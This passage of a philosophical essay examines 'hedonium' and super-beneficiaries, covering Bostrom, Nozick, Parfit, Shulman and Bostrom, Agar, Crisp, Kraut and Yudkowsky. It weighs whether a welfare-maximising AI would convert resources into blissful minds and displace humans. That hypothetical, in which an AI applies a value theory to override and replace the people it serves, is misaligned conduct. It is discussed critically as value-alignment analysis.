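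Hedonium has to be larger to pass these checks. If part of the bliss is remembering an earlier happy moment, the program must store, retrieve and use memories, because otherwise "memory" is just another label. If the bliss includes an expectation that things will get better, the program must be capable of surprise, and its expectations should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. A single happy moment repeated identically across the universe can't satisfy this, since its expectation is either right every time or wrong every time. Armstrong ends up with varied agents that explore, choose and interact, and are also extremely happy. He says he would probably not object to a universe of those, though he doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for them.

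The argument works best against the counter, whose only link to happiness is a word. It is less clearly effective against a detailed simulation of reward circuitry, because pleasure may not be a symbol that needs a meaning. A newborn baby seems to feel pain without any concept of pain, and renaming the chemicals in its brain would not turn the pain into pleasure. Another objection is that if humans with electrodes in their pleasure centres would feel real pleasure while doing nothing, a good enough computer copy of them presumably would too. A defender of Armstrong could answer that a person who never again uses their memories or perceives anything has in effect lost the parts of the brain that do these things, so we should not be confident that the pleasure remains.

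Even if Armstrong is right, premise 4 may still hold. Every mind would need a fixed amount of resources for the machinery of memory, expectation and a world to explore. In the formula above, raising this amount from 4 to 100 cuts the best yield from 0.25 to 0.05 per unit of resources and raises the ideal happiness of each mind from 2 to 10. Hedonium would then consist of fewer minds, each richer and happier, but it would still replace humans if they yielded less than 0.05.

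### Whether a second copy adds anything

An AI that has found the best possible experience would save design work by running it repeatedly, but this helps only if each repeat adds happiness. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain, so a hedonist would have no moral reason to avoid doing it. Torturing someone would also be harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, where chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, nobody could cause or prevent any experience.

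Bostrom's other main argument is that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Scientists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some observers will wrongly measure 3.1 degrees, but we can trust our reading because accurate observers are far more common than mistaken ones. Under Unification, each possible experience would occur only once, however many brains had it, so accurate readings would be no more common than mistaken ones. Bostrom found only one published defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who used it to argue that all conscious life belongs to a single person.

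Under Duplication, an AI can keep copying its best design. Under Unification, a second copy adds no value, so an AI that wanted more pleasure would have to create a different blissful experience each time. This would produce an enormously varied universe rather than a uniform substance. Bostrom's arguments give good reason to expect the copies to count, so variety probably needs some other justification.

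If an AI duplicates a happy mind, it is unclear what counts as two copies. Bostrom imagines slicing the wires of a conscious computer lengthwise and gradually separating the halves. He argues that the number of experiences goes up once an insulating layer is added between the halves, because each could then respond independently to different inputs. Merely imagining a boundary down the middle of each wire adds no experiences. This limits how far an AI could multiply minds by having them share machinery. On his account, two identical minds that share all of it are one mind, so counting them twice would not add any happiness. Playing back a recording of one mind in a thousand places would probably not help either, since a recording cannot respond to anything.

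It also follows that a thick wire produces no more experience than a thin one that does the same job. An efficient AI would therefore split its circuits into the thinnest ones that still work. Very thin circuits may be unreliable, however, and Bostrom argues that as a computer's components become more random, the amount of experience it produces falls smoothly, even if by luck it goes through the right sequence of states. A run might then produce, say, 0.85 of an experience, which would feel the same as a full one, though there would be less of it. If the AI could halve the resources each mind needs by accepting that reduction, it would get 1.7 experiences from the resources that one reliable mind would use. The best hedonium might therefore consist of slightly unreliable minds.

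### What a theory of consciousness would have to settle

To choose among these designs, an AI would need a theory of consciousness that specifies which physical systems feel anything. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely small systems could be conscious. Defenders of these theories can accept this, in which case hedonium could be very simple, or they can add a minimum size and justify the threshold.

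According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when its content becomes available to many specialised parts of the mind at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. Bostrom's bare reward circuit lacks most of those parts, so few remain to receive the content. Defenders of the theory would have to say how many recipients are enough and how capable each must be. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Hedonium would then need to monitor itself, and defenders of these theories would have to decide whether a monitor that falsely reports bliss produces bliss.

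Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure in a physical system. Its defenders generally conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. If they are right, computronium running blissful software would produce almost no happiness, and the AI would have to build hardware with the right structure. Under the theory, when possible conscious systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious, so many minds could not share the same parts. Which structures feel pleasant remains unsettled.

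The other theories leave that question open too, since they are mainly about what makes a state conscious, not what makes it pleasant. Neuroscientists often model positive feeling as a response to outcomes that are better than expected. If pleasure itself works that way, permanent maximum bliss may be impossible, because a mind that learns would come to expect it. Hedonium would then have to keep improving, forget what came before or have a fault that stopped it from learning.

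The amount of pleasure also depends on how its duration is measured. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether the length of a pleasant or painful experience should be measured by clock time or by how long it feels. An AI that ran a happy mind a thousand times faster would produce a thousand times as much pleasure if felt time counts, before accounting for the extra hardware, but no more if clock time counts.

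Biological theories hold that consciousness requires living tissue, or at least something that shares certain properties with it. If they are right, no program is conscious, and hedonium would have to be something like cultured brain tissue with a constant supply of blood. That would take far more resources than efficient software, and the AI would have to find out how much of a body the tissue needs. The tissue might still yield more pleasure per unit of resources than a whole human, who spends much of life asleep, bored or in mild discomfort.

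## Beings that gain more welfare from resources than humans do

Decades before anyone wrote about hedonium, Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) described "utility monsters", individual beings that gain enormously more welfare from any sacrifice of others than those others lose. Total welfare rises whenever someone gives a meal or an organ to a utility monster, so utilitarianism seems to require people to keep giving until they have nothing left. Nozick found this unacceptable. He thought that morality contains "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person however much good it would achieve, and a theory that only adds up welfare can't include such limits. His objection applies even if utility monsters don't exist, because it requires only that utilitarianism would give the wrong answer if they did.

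In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2021) classifies monsters by how their gains change as they receive more resources, which affects how much they take. Suppose a human with x units of resources has a welfare of 10√x and needs at least one unit to stay alive, while the monster gains a fixed amount, m, from every unit. If m is 1, total welfare is highest when each human has 25 units, because another unit would add as much to the monster's welfare as to the human's. If m is 5, each human gets one unit. The monster takes everything only when m is above 10, since a human's first unit yields 10. Barta calls a monster that takes everything "universal" and finds the milder kinds much easier to accept. Premise 4 requires hedonium to be universal, so it must yield more welfare per unit than a human living on whatever amount yields the most welfare per unit, which may be far less than a rich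 person uses today.

### Parfit's reply, and a monster made of many people

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubted that anyone can imagine Nozick's monster. Billions of people would be living on starvation rations, and a small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve them. For total welfare to be highest anyway, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as any life we know. Parfit compared the gap to the one between the best human life and the life of an oyster, if oysters are conscious at all. He added that if we could imagine such a being, it might seem godlike, and we might become less sure that we have a right to equality with it. He still allowed that an impossible case can partly test a moral principle. In a later essay, *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986), he said that we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot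 even imagine, so Nozick's monster is not a good objection. Barta takes Parfit's point to be that no such monster exists. He replies that people may one day be able to build one as an artificial sentient being, and that utilitarianism might then oblige them to.

Parfit also argued against the total view, using his own version of Nozick's monster. He imagined a population, Z, so large that it has the greatest total happiness of any outcome, although each life in it is barely worth living. Like Nozick's monster, Z takes the place of billions of people with excellent lives, but its extra happiness comes from the number of lives. Z is easy to imagine because we know roughly what a drab life is like and only have to suppose that there are very many of them.

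Parfit thought that nobody could create Z in practice, because each person uses resources before their life becomes worth living at all. In the earlier example of minds that need 4 + w² units, the fixed 4 units had the same effect and made barely happy minds a poor use of resources. But Parfit considered this obstacle merely technical, so he thought Z was still a fair test of the total view.

### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

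The idea of ranking beings by efficiency is older than Nozick's monster. Parfit quotes Mackay, who compared sentient beings to boilers. Mackay wrote that Justice will pick the beings that are best at converting resources into happiness, just as an engineer picks the boilers that are best at turning energy into steam.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They avoid "utility monster" because it is a rude name for someone who may simply have great needs or a wonderful life. They distinguish super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", beings with superhuman moral status, whose interests count for more than a human's even when they are no stronger.

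The idea of a super-patient relies on the view, defended by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that moral status comes in degrees. Kagan thinks we should weight an interest, such as avoiding a certain amount of suffering, by the status of the being that has it, and that this status depends on the being's psychological attributes and potential. If a human has a status of 1 and another being has a status of 3, the same headache counts three times as much in the second being. A super-beneficiary with a status of 1 could have an equally strong claim to a painkiller, but only because the pill would do it three times as much good. Many philosophers reject super-patients because they think humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. Kagan replies that the capacities thought to give humans their status could exist to a superhuman degree.

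Under total hedonistic utilitarianism, a given amount of pleasure counts the same in a god as in a mouse, whatever their moral status. The argument for hedonium therefore needs only super-beneficiaries, not super-patients. Super-patients are more of a problem for people who believe rational beings have a special dignity and reject utilitarianism for that reason.

### How a digital mind could get more from the same resources

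Shulman and Bostrom list several ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, including by choosing the best size for a mind. Some of these ways depend on a particular theory of welfare.

The cost of supporting a mind matters on almost any theory that grants digital minds moral status. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than a human brain and body, and virtual goods to be cheaper than houses and transport. A digital mind also need not suffer from bad weather, disease or old age. In their example, the same amount of energy can either keep one human alive for a month or run ten digital minds for a year, which gives the digital minds 120 months of life in total. If a month is equally good for a human and for a digital mind, the digital minds yield 120 times as much welfare. Even if their months were only a hundredth as good as ours, they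 would still yield 1.2 times as much.

However, the figures are hypothetical. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom offer hardly any evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to sustain, apart from the falling price of hardware. He suspects that many people who speculate about the future share this assumption without checking it. The assumption is plausible for the distant future, since the human body did not evolve to produce welfare efficiently, but nobody can calculate how much cheaper digital minds would be without knowing how much computation a conscious mind needs.

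Running a digital mind faster doesn't necessarily produce more welfare from the same resources. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think a humanlike digital mind could run thousands of times faster than a human, and perhaps millions. If felt time is the right measure, as they argue, one calendar year could contain thousands of years of life. But a faster mind needs more hardware. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, estimates that doubling the speed takes close to double the hardware budget, up to speeds well above ours. If a mind costs c and has a welfare of w at normal speed, it costs about sc and has a welfare of sw at s times the speed, so its yield is still about w/c. Digital minds that are 120 times as efficient as humans therefore don't become 120,000 times as efficient when they run 1,000 times faster. Over a calendar year,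 the same budget can run ten minds at normal speed or one mind at ten times the speed, and the total is about ten years of life either way.

Speed does raise the amount of welfare that one mind can gain. A billionaire can't buy a second lifetime, and most of what she can buy adds less and less to her welfare. A digital mind could keep buying extra years of experience at a nearly constant price until it approached the limits of the technology, which makes it resemble the monster with a fixed m. Parfit could not imagine a life a million times better than ours, but a life a million times longer is easier to imagine. Speed also matters to people who think we should benefit existing beings instead of creating new ones, because a mind that is already running can be sped up.

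Two more routes concern pleasure, so they require a theory, such as hedonism, on which pleasure contributes to welfare. Hedonic skew means spending more time in the better states that humans can already experience. Hunger limits our enjoyment of food, boredom dulls whatever we repeat, and not everyone can enjoy high status because it requires ranking above others. A designer could remove these limits from a digital mind. Unlike a gain in speed, this gain would multiply the advantage of a lower cost of living. If the average human month contained a fifth as much pleasure as the best months, and a digital mind could have only the best kind without more hardware, the ratio of 120 would become 600.

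Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist would not object, as long as something else kept the hardware working. But if the best life contains a balance of different goods, a being that never gets bored might have a worse life than a human, because it has little reason to move on from the first good it enjoys.

Hedonic range, which means experiencing levels of bliss that no human brain can reach, is more speculative. Mathers doubted that maximum intensity can differ between minds, because it is notoriously hard to say what would make one person's pleasure more intense than another's. He favoured treating the most intense experiences of all conscious minds as equal. A commenter replied that we could start with a digital copy of a human brain and make a series of changes that each clearly intensify its experiences. The resulting mind's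 experiences should be more intense than the original's, even if nobody could say by how much.

The commenter also found a flaw in treating the extremes as equal. Suppose your worst suffering is 40 times as intense as your greatest pleasure, while my worst suffering is only 20 times as intense as my greatest pleasure. If we set both our greatest pleasures at 1, our worst sufferings are −40 and −20, and if we make the sufferings equal, the pleasures no longer match. Mathers conceded that his solution probably fails for this reason. Superhuman bliss therefore remains possible, but an AI trying to quantify it would face the problem of units again.

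Preference theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a programmer could create a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a certain red button once. Satisfying such a mind would take very few resources, and it might not need to be conscious if having a preference depends only on how a system behaves. Some preference theorists exclude unreasonable wishes, such as a wish to count blades of grass, or require the mind to endorse its own wishes. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could meet these requirements too, for instance by creating minds that want love and knowledge and can easily find them in virtual reality. The argument is strong if one accepts a preference theory, but many people would take the mind that wishes only for fourteen stars as a reason not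 to accept one.

Stronger preferences are much harder to make sense of. In the standard theory of utility, the numbers that represent an agent's preferences only describe its choices. If u describes them correctly, so does au + b for any positive a, so multiplying every number by a million doesn't make the agent want anything more. Comparing two agents requires a common scale. Some scales weight every agent equally, which rules out super-beneficiaries of this type but may give a thermostat as much weight as a person. Others are based on emotional signs of desire or on what the agents could get by bargaining, though using bargaining comes close to accepting that might makes right. Mathers finds little argument in the paper that digital minds would have stronger preferences on any of these scales, and this route to being a super-beneficiary looks like the weakest.

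Objective list theories count goods such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue as part of welfare, whether or not they bring pleasure. A superintelligent mind could know more than any human and pursue longer, more intricate projects. It could begin its life with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motive to act on it, whereas every adult human has done something wrong. Shulman and Bostrom imagine reducing friendship to its components, such as loyalty and mutual understanding, and reassembling them more efficiently. Mathers asks whether maximising one of these goods would crowd out the others. It is also unclear how much achievement or friendship a unit of energy can produce, so this argument gives more support to the claim that digital lives could be better than ours than to the claim that they would produce welfare more efficiently.

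### Outweighing us one at a time or all together

The first route on Shulman and Bostrom's list is reproduction, which requires no particular theory of welfare. Anyone with hardware can copy a program, and manufacturers will keep making hardware as long as the work of digital minds pays for it. The number of digital minds could therefore grow exponentially and exceed the human population within a fraction of a human lifetime.

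Mathers objects that reproduction doesn't belong on the list, because Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual that is better than humans at converting resources into welfare. A trillion digital minds would probably have more total welfare than humans do, but they could still be less efficient than humans, both individually and as a group. Mathers allows that the subsection on reproduction may simply be in the wrong place.

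The objection matters because the argument about hedonium depends on efficiency. Suppose humans and digital minds both produce one unit of welfare per unit of resources. Replacing the last humans with digital minds would not increase total welfare, even if the digital minds already outnumbered them a million to one. Numbers would still matter in other conflicts. If a single safety measure could save either a city of humans or a data centre running a billion minds, most people who decide by total welfare would save the data centre, regardless of how efficient its residents were.

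Reproduction can also make each life worse. If copying continues until digital workers earn only what it costs to run them, their owners will have a reason to delete a mind as soon as a more productive version comes out. Many digital minds might then live very short lives when they could have lived for a long time. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this would give them a strong claim to resources that extend their lives.

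### Why the problem is not only for utilitarians

Someone who rejects utilitarianism can deny that humans have to give everything they own to whoever would benefit most. Many deontologists consider it admirable but optional to give away one's own possessions, and wrong to take other people's. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans could still lose a great deal under principles that most people accept today, such as equal treatment by the state and the freedom to have children.

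Their main example is a basic income, which governments might introduce if AI put most people out of work. Suppose that a human needs 120 units a month to survive and a digital mind needs 1, and that a government has 240 million units a month to distribute. If there are a million humans, each receives 240 units. If 99 million digital citizens then join the scheme, the equal payment drops to 2.4 units, which is more than twice what a digital mind needs but only a fiftieth of what a human needs. Dividing the money to do the most good would not save the humans either, because 120 units can keep one human or 120 digital minds alive for the month.

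Mathers replies that equal treatment need not mean equal payments. Disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others don't, and few people consider this unfair. If the government pays each citizen what they need to survive, the humans cost 120 million units and the digital minds 99 million, so it can support everyone with 21 million left over. But this works only until there are 120 million digital minds. If the new copies earn just enough to run themselves, they pay no tax into the fund, and any further copy that claims support leaves someone short.

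The trouble comes from unlimited copying as well as from differences in need. Shulman and Bostrom think a society could limit copying without treating digital minds as inferior. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would presumably restrict the number or require parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep. Voting raises a similar problem, since a digital majority could change the tax system or abolish human property rights. A government might make anyone who copies themselves share one vote with their copies. These rules seem fair, but they would have to be in place before the digital population became large enough to vote them down.

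### Pressure from insects

Humans may also lose their priority to very small minds. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), review recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane on what we owe to animals and machines. They begin with two claims that many people find reasonable: we owe a being moral concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, and many insects have at least a millionth of an average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so their combined capacity would equal that of ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the human population.

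This is again a claim about numbers. To compare efficiency instead, suppose an insect weighs a milligram and has a millionth of a human's capacity for welfare. A 70-kilogram human weighs as much as 70 million such insects, which together would have 70 times the human's capacity. On those assumptions, insects would be super-beneficiaries by weight, though capacity for welfare is not the same as happiness. Sebo notes that most insects die very young, so their lives may contain more suffering than pleasure.

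In an earlier article, Sebo accepted the "rebugnant conclusion" that if we had to choose between a human population and an ant population with more total pleasure, we should choose the ants, other things being equal. He thinks that in practice we should keep humans around, partly because they could look after other creatures and one day spread happy beings through the galaxy. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this protects us only while we are useful. Birch avoids such conclusions by letting panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. The reviewers calculate that if a panel gave each species seats according to its population, its likely degree of sentience and the chance that it is sentient at all, insects would have about a hundred times as many seats as humans. They doubt that a real panel would look like this, but they find nothing in Birch's principles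 to justify giving humans a much larger share.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also apply this argument to people who value rationality or depth of feeling above pleasure. If these qualities put a human above any number of ants, a future AI with more of them should presumably rank above us. They consider it suspiciously self-serving to reply that humans have just crossed the only threshold that matters. They claim only that our priority is in serious danger if certain common principles are true, and they take no side on whether to accept humanity's demotion or to reject some of the principles because the demotion is absurd.

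### Agar's case against creating such beings

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, agrees that there could be "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons, but concludes that we should not create them. In Shulman and Bostrom's terms, post-persons are super-patients.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and be held accountable for it has crossed the threshold, and reasoning better adds nothing to their moral status. Agar answers that large differences above a threshold may still matter even if small ones don't. A language school puts students with somewhat different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but it still has an advanced class. He then argues by induction that because rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have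 more, there is probably a further level in the vast range of abilities above ours. He says we can't describe it because anyone who understood the reasoning that defines the higher level would already belong to it. Three levels are not much evidence for a fourth, but Agar needs only a moderate probability that it exists, because he thinks the harm would be so great.

Agar assumes that post-persons will treat us only in ways that morality permits, but he fears that morality will permit them to do us a lot of harm. Most people think it can be right to sacrifice a few people to prevent a catastrophe, as when workers die to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. They don't think it right to sacrifice people merely to obtain benefits, which is why medical experiments on humans have strict rules. Agar thinks we will keep this protection if it depends on our capacity to reason, but will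 lose it when post-persons arrive if it depends on our being the highest-ranking beings involved.

Agar favours the second explanation, since people already feed carrots to rabbits and perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find cures for human diseases. Post-persons might use us in their own medical research. He doesn't expect them to compensate us either. A monkey that helped to develop a treatment for Parkinson's disease doesn't get the treatment before human patients do. The philosopher Thomas Douglas suggested to him that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar replied that the differences between rocks, sheep and people are all large, so the next difference would probably be large too.

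Agar's analogy with monkeys is open to doubt. Many people think that experimenting on monkeys is wrong, and if it is, the way humans treat animals is poor evidence of how beings with better moral judgement would treat us.

Agar thinks that if post-persons come to exist, we will have no complaint about the sacrifices they impose on us, though we will have one against whoever created them. He regards post-persons as "especially morally needy beings" and holds that nobody has a duty to create a being with needs, so we can avoid the conflict by not creating them.

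*The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas, 2012), a reply to Agar, accepts that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them must be wrong. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) also grants the possibility, but objects that Agar's argument is biased in favour of ordinary persons. A total utilitarian would go further, since on the total view the good lives of new beings are a reason to create them. Agar claims that we have no duty to do so, which amounts to rejecting premise 2, at least as a guide to action. An AI that accepted all six premises would treat the great capacity for welfare of Agar's needy beings as a reason to create them.

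## Whether pleasure without a life is worth producing

Premise 1 lets an AI leave out memory, friendship and knowledge. If those things are part of a good life, hedonium may be worth much less than the amount of pleasure in it suggests, and perhaps nothing.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the same book as the utility monster. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You would pick two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside you would think it was really happening.

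Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just feel as though we are doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither kind nor cruel. For this reason Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. In 1989 he added a case without a machine. A man enjoys his artistic success, his marriage and his children, but the critics snicker at him, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few parents would want that life for their child, however happy it felt.

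Many philosophers think the experience machine refutes hedonism outright, but Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, warns that its implications are more complex than people usually realise. An important complication here is that anyone who enters the machine gives up a family, a job and plans, whereas hedonium made from an asteroid has no previous life to lose. People who refuse to plug in may be doing so only because they want to keep the lives they have.

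Hedonists also attribute the refusal to enter the machine to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. One test is to imagine learning that you have been in the machine all along and can now leave. If you would stay for the sake of the friends you seem to have, contact with reality was probably not your main reason for refusing to enter.

Crisp's defence of hedonism, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), describes a version of the experience machine in which nobody has to choose whether to enter. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and is brave and loving, and she enjoys all of it. Q has been in the machine since birth and has exactly the same experiences as P. Hedonism implies that their lives went equally well, and Crisp admits that most of us will recoil from this. Status quo bias can't easily explain that reaction, because neither woman swaps one life for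 another, and Q, like hedonium, has no earlier life to lose.

Q is still much better off than hedonium in one respect, because she seems to have friends and a career. But bare reward circuitry has no beliefs that could be false, so the objection to living in an illusion doesn't apply to it. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, gives an objection that does. In his example, a three-year-old enters the machine to taste chocolate cake without interruption. She comes out at five, has never known anything better and chooses the same again. Kraut thinks it makes no difference that the cake is an illusion, because a child who did nothing but eat real cake, without ever feeling ill, would be just as badly off. Her life is bad because it is so narrow, and hedonium's experience could be even narrower.

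Kraut nevertheless agrees with hedonists that welfare consists entirely of experience. He rejects only their claim that pleasure is all that makes an experience good. If you had looked forward to hearing a famous orchestra, you would be disappointed to get the pleasure of the concert without the sound.

### How a hedonist can explain the reaction

Crisp suggests that hedonism can explain why we value achievement and truth for their own sake. People who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it, while those who care about their work or their friends usually enjoy life more. A hedonist therefore has reason to encourage the attitudes that make the machine seem repellent. Crisp also speculates that hunter-gatherers rewarded successful members of the group with food and esteem, which could have taught people to prize achievement whether or not it was good for them. This explains how we might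 have come to value achievement by mistake, but it doesn't show that we are mistaken. As Crisp acknowledges, evolution presumably shaped our love of pleasure too.

Crisp is more persuasive when he introduces R, who does everything P does but takes no pleasure in any of it. R's life is hard to see as good for her. A critic can agree and conclude that a good life needs pleasure as well as other things. Crisp objects that if appreciating a novel adds to our welfare when we enjoy it, it should also add something when we don't. But welfare could work like the area of a rectangle, which is zero when the height is zero, however wide the rectangle is. R's life and pure bliss could then both contain very little welfare. The comparison can't be exact, because a baby's pleasures seem good for the baby even though it has achieved nothing, but it shows that Crisp's objection doesn't settle the matter.

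In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, the philosopher Ben Bramble doubts that biases fully explain our reaction to the experience machine. He suggests that the machine might not be able to provide the most intense and varied pleasures, those of love and friendship, because these depend on someone who really loves you. Someone who only pretends to love you will sooner or later be too impatient, or fail to notice that you need comforting. If Bramble is right, even a hedonistic AI might have to create minds that love one another to produce these pleasures.

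### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp's other test concerns quantity. In it, you are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can be as long as you like.

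Suppose Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 0.01. Haydn's total over 77 years is 77,000, which the oyster passes after 7.7 million years. Simple hedonism implies that an oyster life longer than that is better than Haydn's. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted a similar conclusion in 1927, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that some people still do. The total view also adds up pleasure across minds, so an AI could produce more value than Haydn's life contains by creating enough oysters.

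A hedonist can reply that nobody has a reliable sense of such numbers. Most of us picture 7.7 million years and 7.7 billion years in much the same way, although the second contains a thousand times as much pleasure. We may also imagine being bored, which the oyster never is. These are reasonable grounds for caution about our intuitions. Kraut claims that experience entitles us to judge that the best human lives are better than any length of mild pleasure, but we know from experience only what mild pleasure is like, not what millions of years of it would add up to.

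Kraut considers four ways to resist McTaggart's conclusion. One is that the oyster may have no conception of itself as lasting through time, in which case each day's pleasure is good for it then but its life does not keep getting better. Another is that its pleasure may stop being good for it after a while, and a third is that its pleasure may add less and less, so that its welfare never exceeds some limit. These three ideas would not stop an AI that accepted the total view, because it could count each momentary pleasure separately or create a new mind whenever the old one approached its limit.

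Kraut favors the view that some goods are of a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of a lower good. He compares a student who writes many C papers with one who writes fewer A papers. Writing more C papers would never make the first the better student. On this view, if the pleasures of hedonium are a lower good, no amount of them could match a rich human life.

John Stuart Mill tried to reach a similar result within hedonism by distinguishing higher from lower pleasures. He thought that people who knew both would not give up the higher ones for any quantity of the lower. The usual objection is that if the higher pleasures are simply more pleasant, the distinction adds nothing to intensity and duration. If they are better because they are noble, then something besides pleasure matters. Crisp replies with the example of a woman who has enjoyed both a glass of cold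 lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*. She would never enjoy any amount of lemonade as much as the novel. On Crisp's account, the novel's wit and characters explain why she enjoyed it so much, but only the enjoyment is good for her.

Bramble adds that bodily pleasures may seem stronger than they are because they come on suddenly and have a definite location. The pleasures of love and learning build up slowly while our attention is elsewhere, so they may be much stronger than we notice.

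These replies help a hedonist prefer Haydn's life to the oyster's, but they describe what humans enjoy, and an AI could design minds that enjoy other things. Crisp considers a case like this, in which the angel also alters your desires so that, as an oyster, you would want the oyster's experiences very strongly. He concludes that the hedonist must accept that the oyster's life could then be better for you. At the time, he took pleasure to be an experience that someone wants because of how it feels. The published version, *Hedonism reconsidered* (Crisp 2006), instead defends the view that enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". On that view, the angel would have to strengthen the feeling rather than the desire, which a designer of hedonium would also want to do.

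### When maximum pleasure no longer means happy lives

Utilitarians who want to fill the galaxies with welfare often picture happy lives, in which people, perhaps digital ones, fall in love, learn things and make plans. For now, producing more pleasure means improving lives, because the beings we know to feel pleasure all have lives of some kind. An AI that could design minds from scratch would not need to create lives to produce pleasure. Suppose a woman learns that her missing son is safe. The AI could run her ten seconds of joy over and over without ever simulating the thirty years of her life that led up to them.

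Even giving the minds company might be wasteful. If each of 1,000 minds has to keep a mental model of every other, the AI must maintain 999,000 models, whereas solitary minds need none. Unless friendship made the minds a good deal happier, the AI would produce more pleasure with the same resources by keeping them solitary.

A hedonist can reply that pleasure requires consciousness, which may require beliefs, plans or a sense of time. The most efficient pleasure might then involve something like a life, much as Armstrong expected of genuine hedonium. But anyone reassured by this must think that pleasure without a life would be a poor thing to fill the universe with. They already value lives as well as pleasure, and saying so would be safer than relying on a particular theory of consciousness. A hedonist who doesn't need the reassurance can accept whatever the AI produces, but shouldn't make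 it sound attractive by describing happy digital families.

Someone could also hold that pleasure is good only as part of a life. On this view, the repeated ten seconds of pleasure would not be good, but we would still need to know what a life contributes and whether a life is valuable in itself. If a life must include beliefs and plans, the pleasures of some animals may not count either.

### How much one missing value could cost

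Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, thinks that humans value many different things and that leaving out one of them can ruin the rest. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morality in detail. In one of his examples, an AI that shares our values except for our dislike of boredom finds the best possible experience and has minds repeat it forever. In another, an AI that doesn't care about contact with reality puts everyone in experience machines. He thinks more than one omission would be this disastrous, but not every omission.

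Yudkowsky anticipates the complaint that this is parochial, and that strange beings could find great value in goals nothing like ours. He expects a good future to be incomprehensible to people today, but thinks it would still have to develop from human values.

This gives a hedonist little reason to change their mind. If hedonism is true, a world without boredom loses nothing, and Yudkowsky has described a future that people would dislike but that isn't bad. He does give an idea of how much we could lose if hedonism is false. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes the risk in both directions. If knowledge and friendship are part of welfare, a future full of blissful "happiness machines" could lose almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future of striving, learning and friendship could be a tremendous waste of resources.

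Lacking one value could make a future this much worse if values multiply rather than add. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose hedonium scores 1 out of 1 for happiness but only 0.01 for each of the other two. Adding the scores gives 1.02 out of 3, about a third of the maximum, while multiplying them gives 0.0001, a ten-thousandth of the maximum. In their own illustration, five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The factors average one half, but the expected value of their product is only about 0.03. They present this as a toy model, and we can't infer from it whether happiness and autonomy really combine this way.

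### Whether blissful minds need variety

Bramble defends a form of hedonism in which a pleasure adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes unless it is new in some way. His example is the philosopher Fred Feldman's character Porky, who spends years in a pigsty enjoying crude sexual pleasures. Porky soon runs out of new pleasures, so further years don't improve his life, whereas friends and books keep providing new ones. Bramble accepts that a daily cup of coffee can be worth having, because it may refresh us for other things or taste subtly different in new company.

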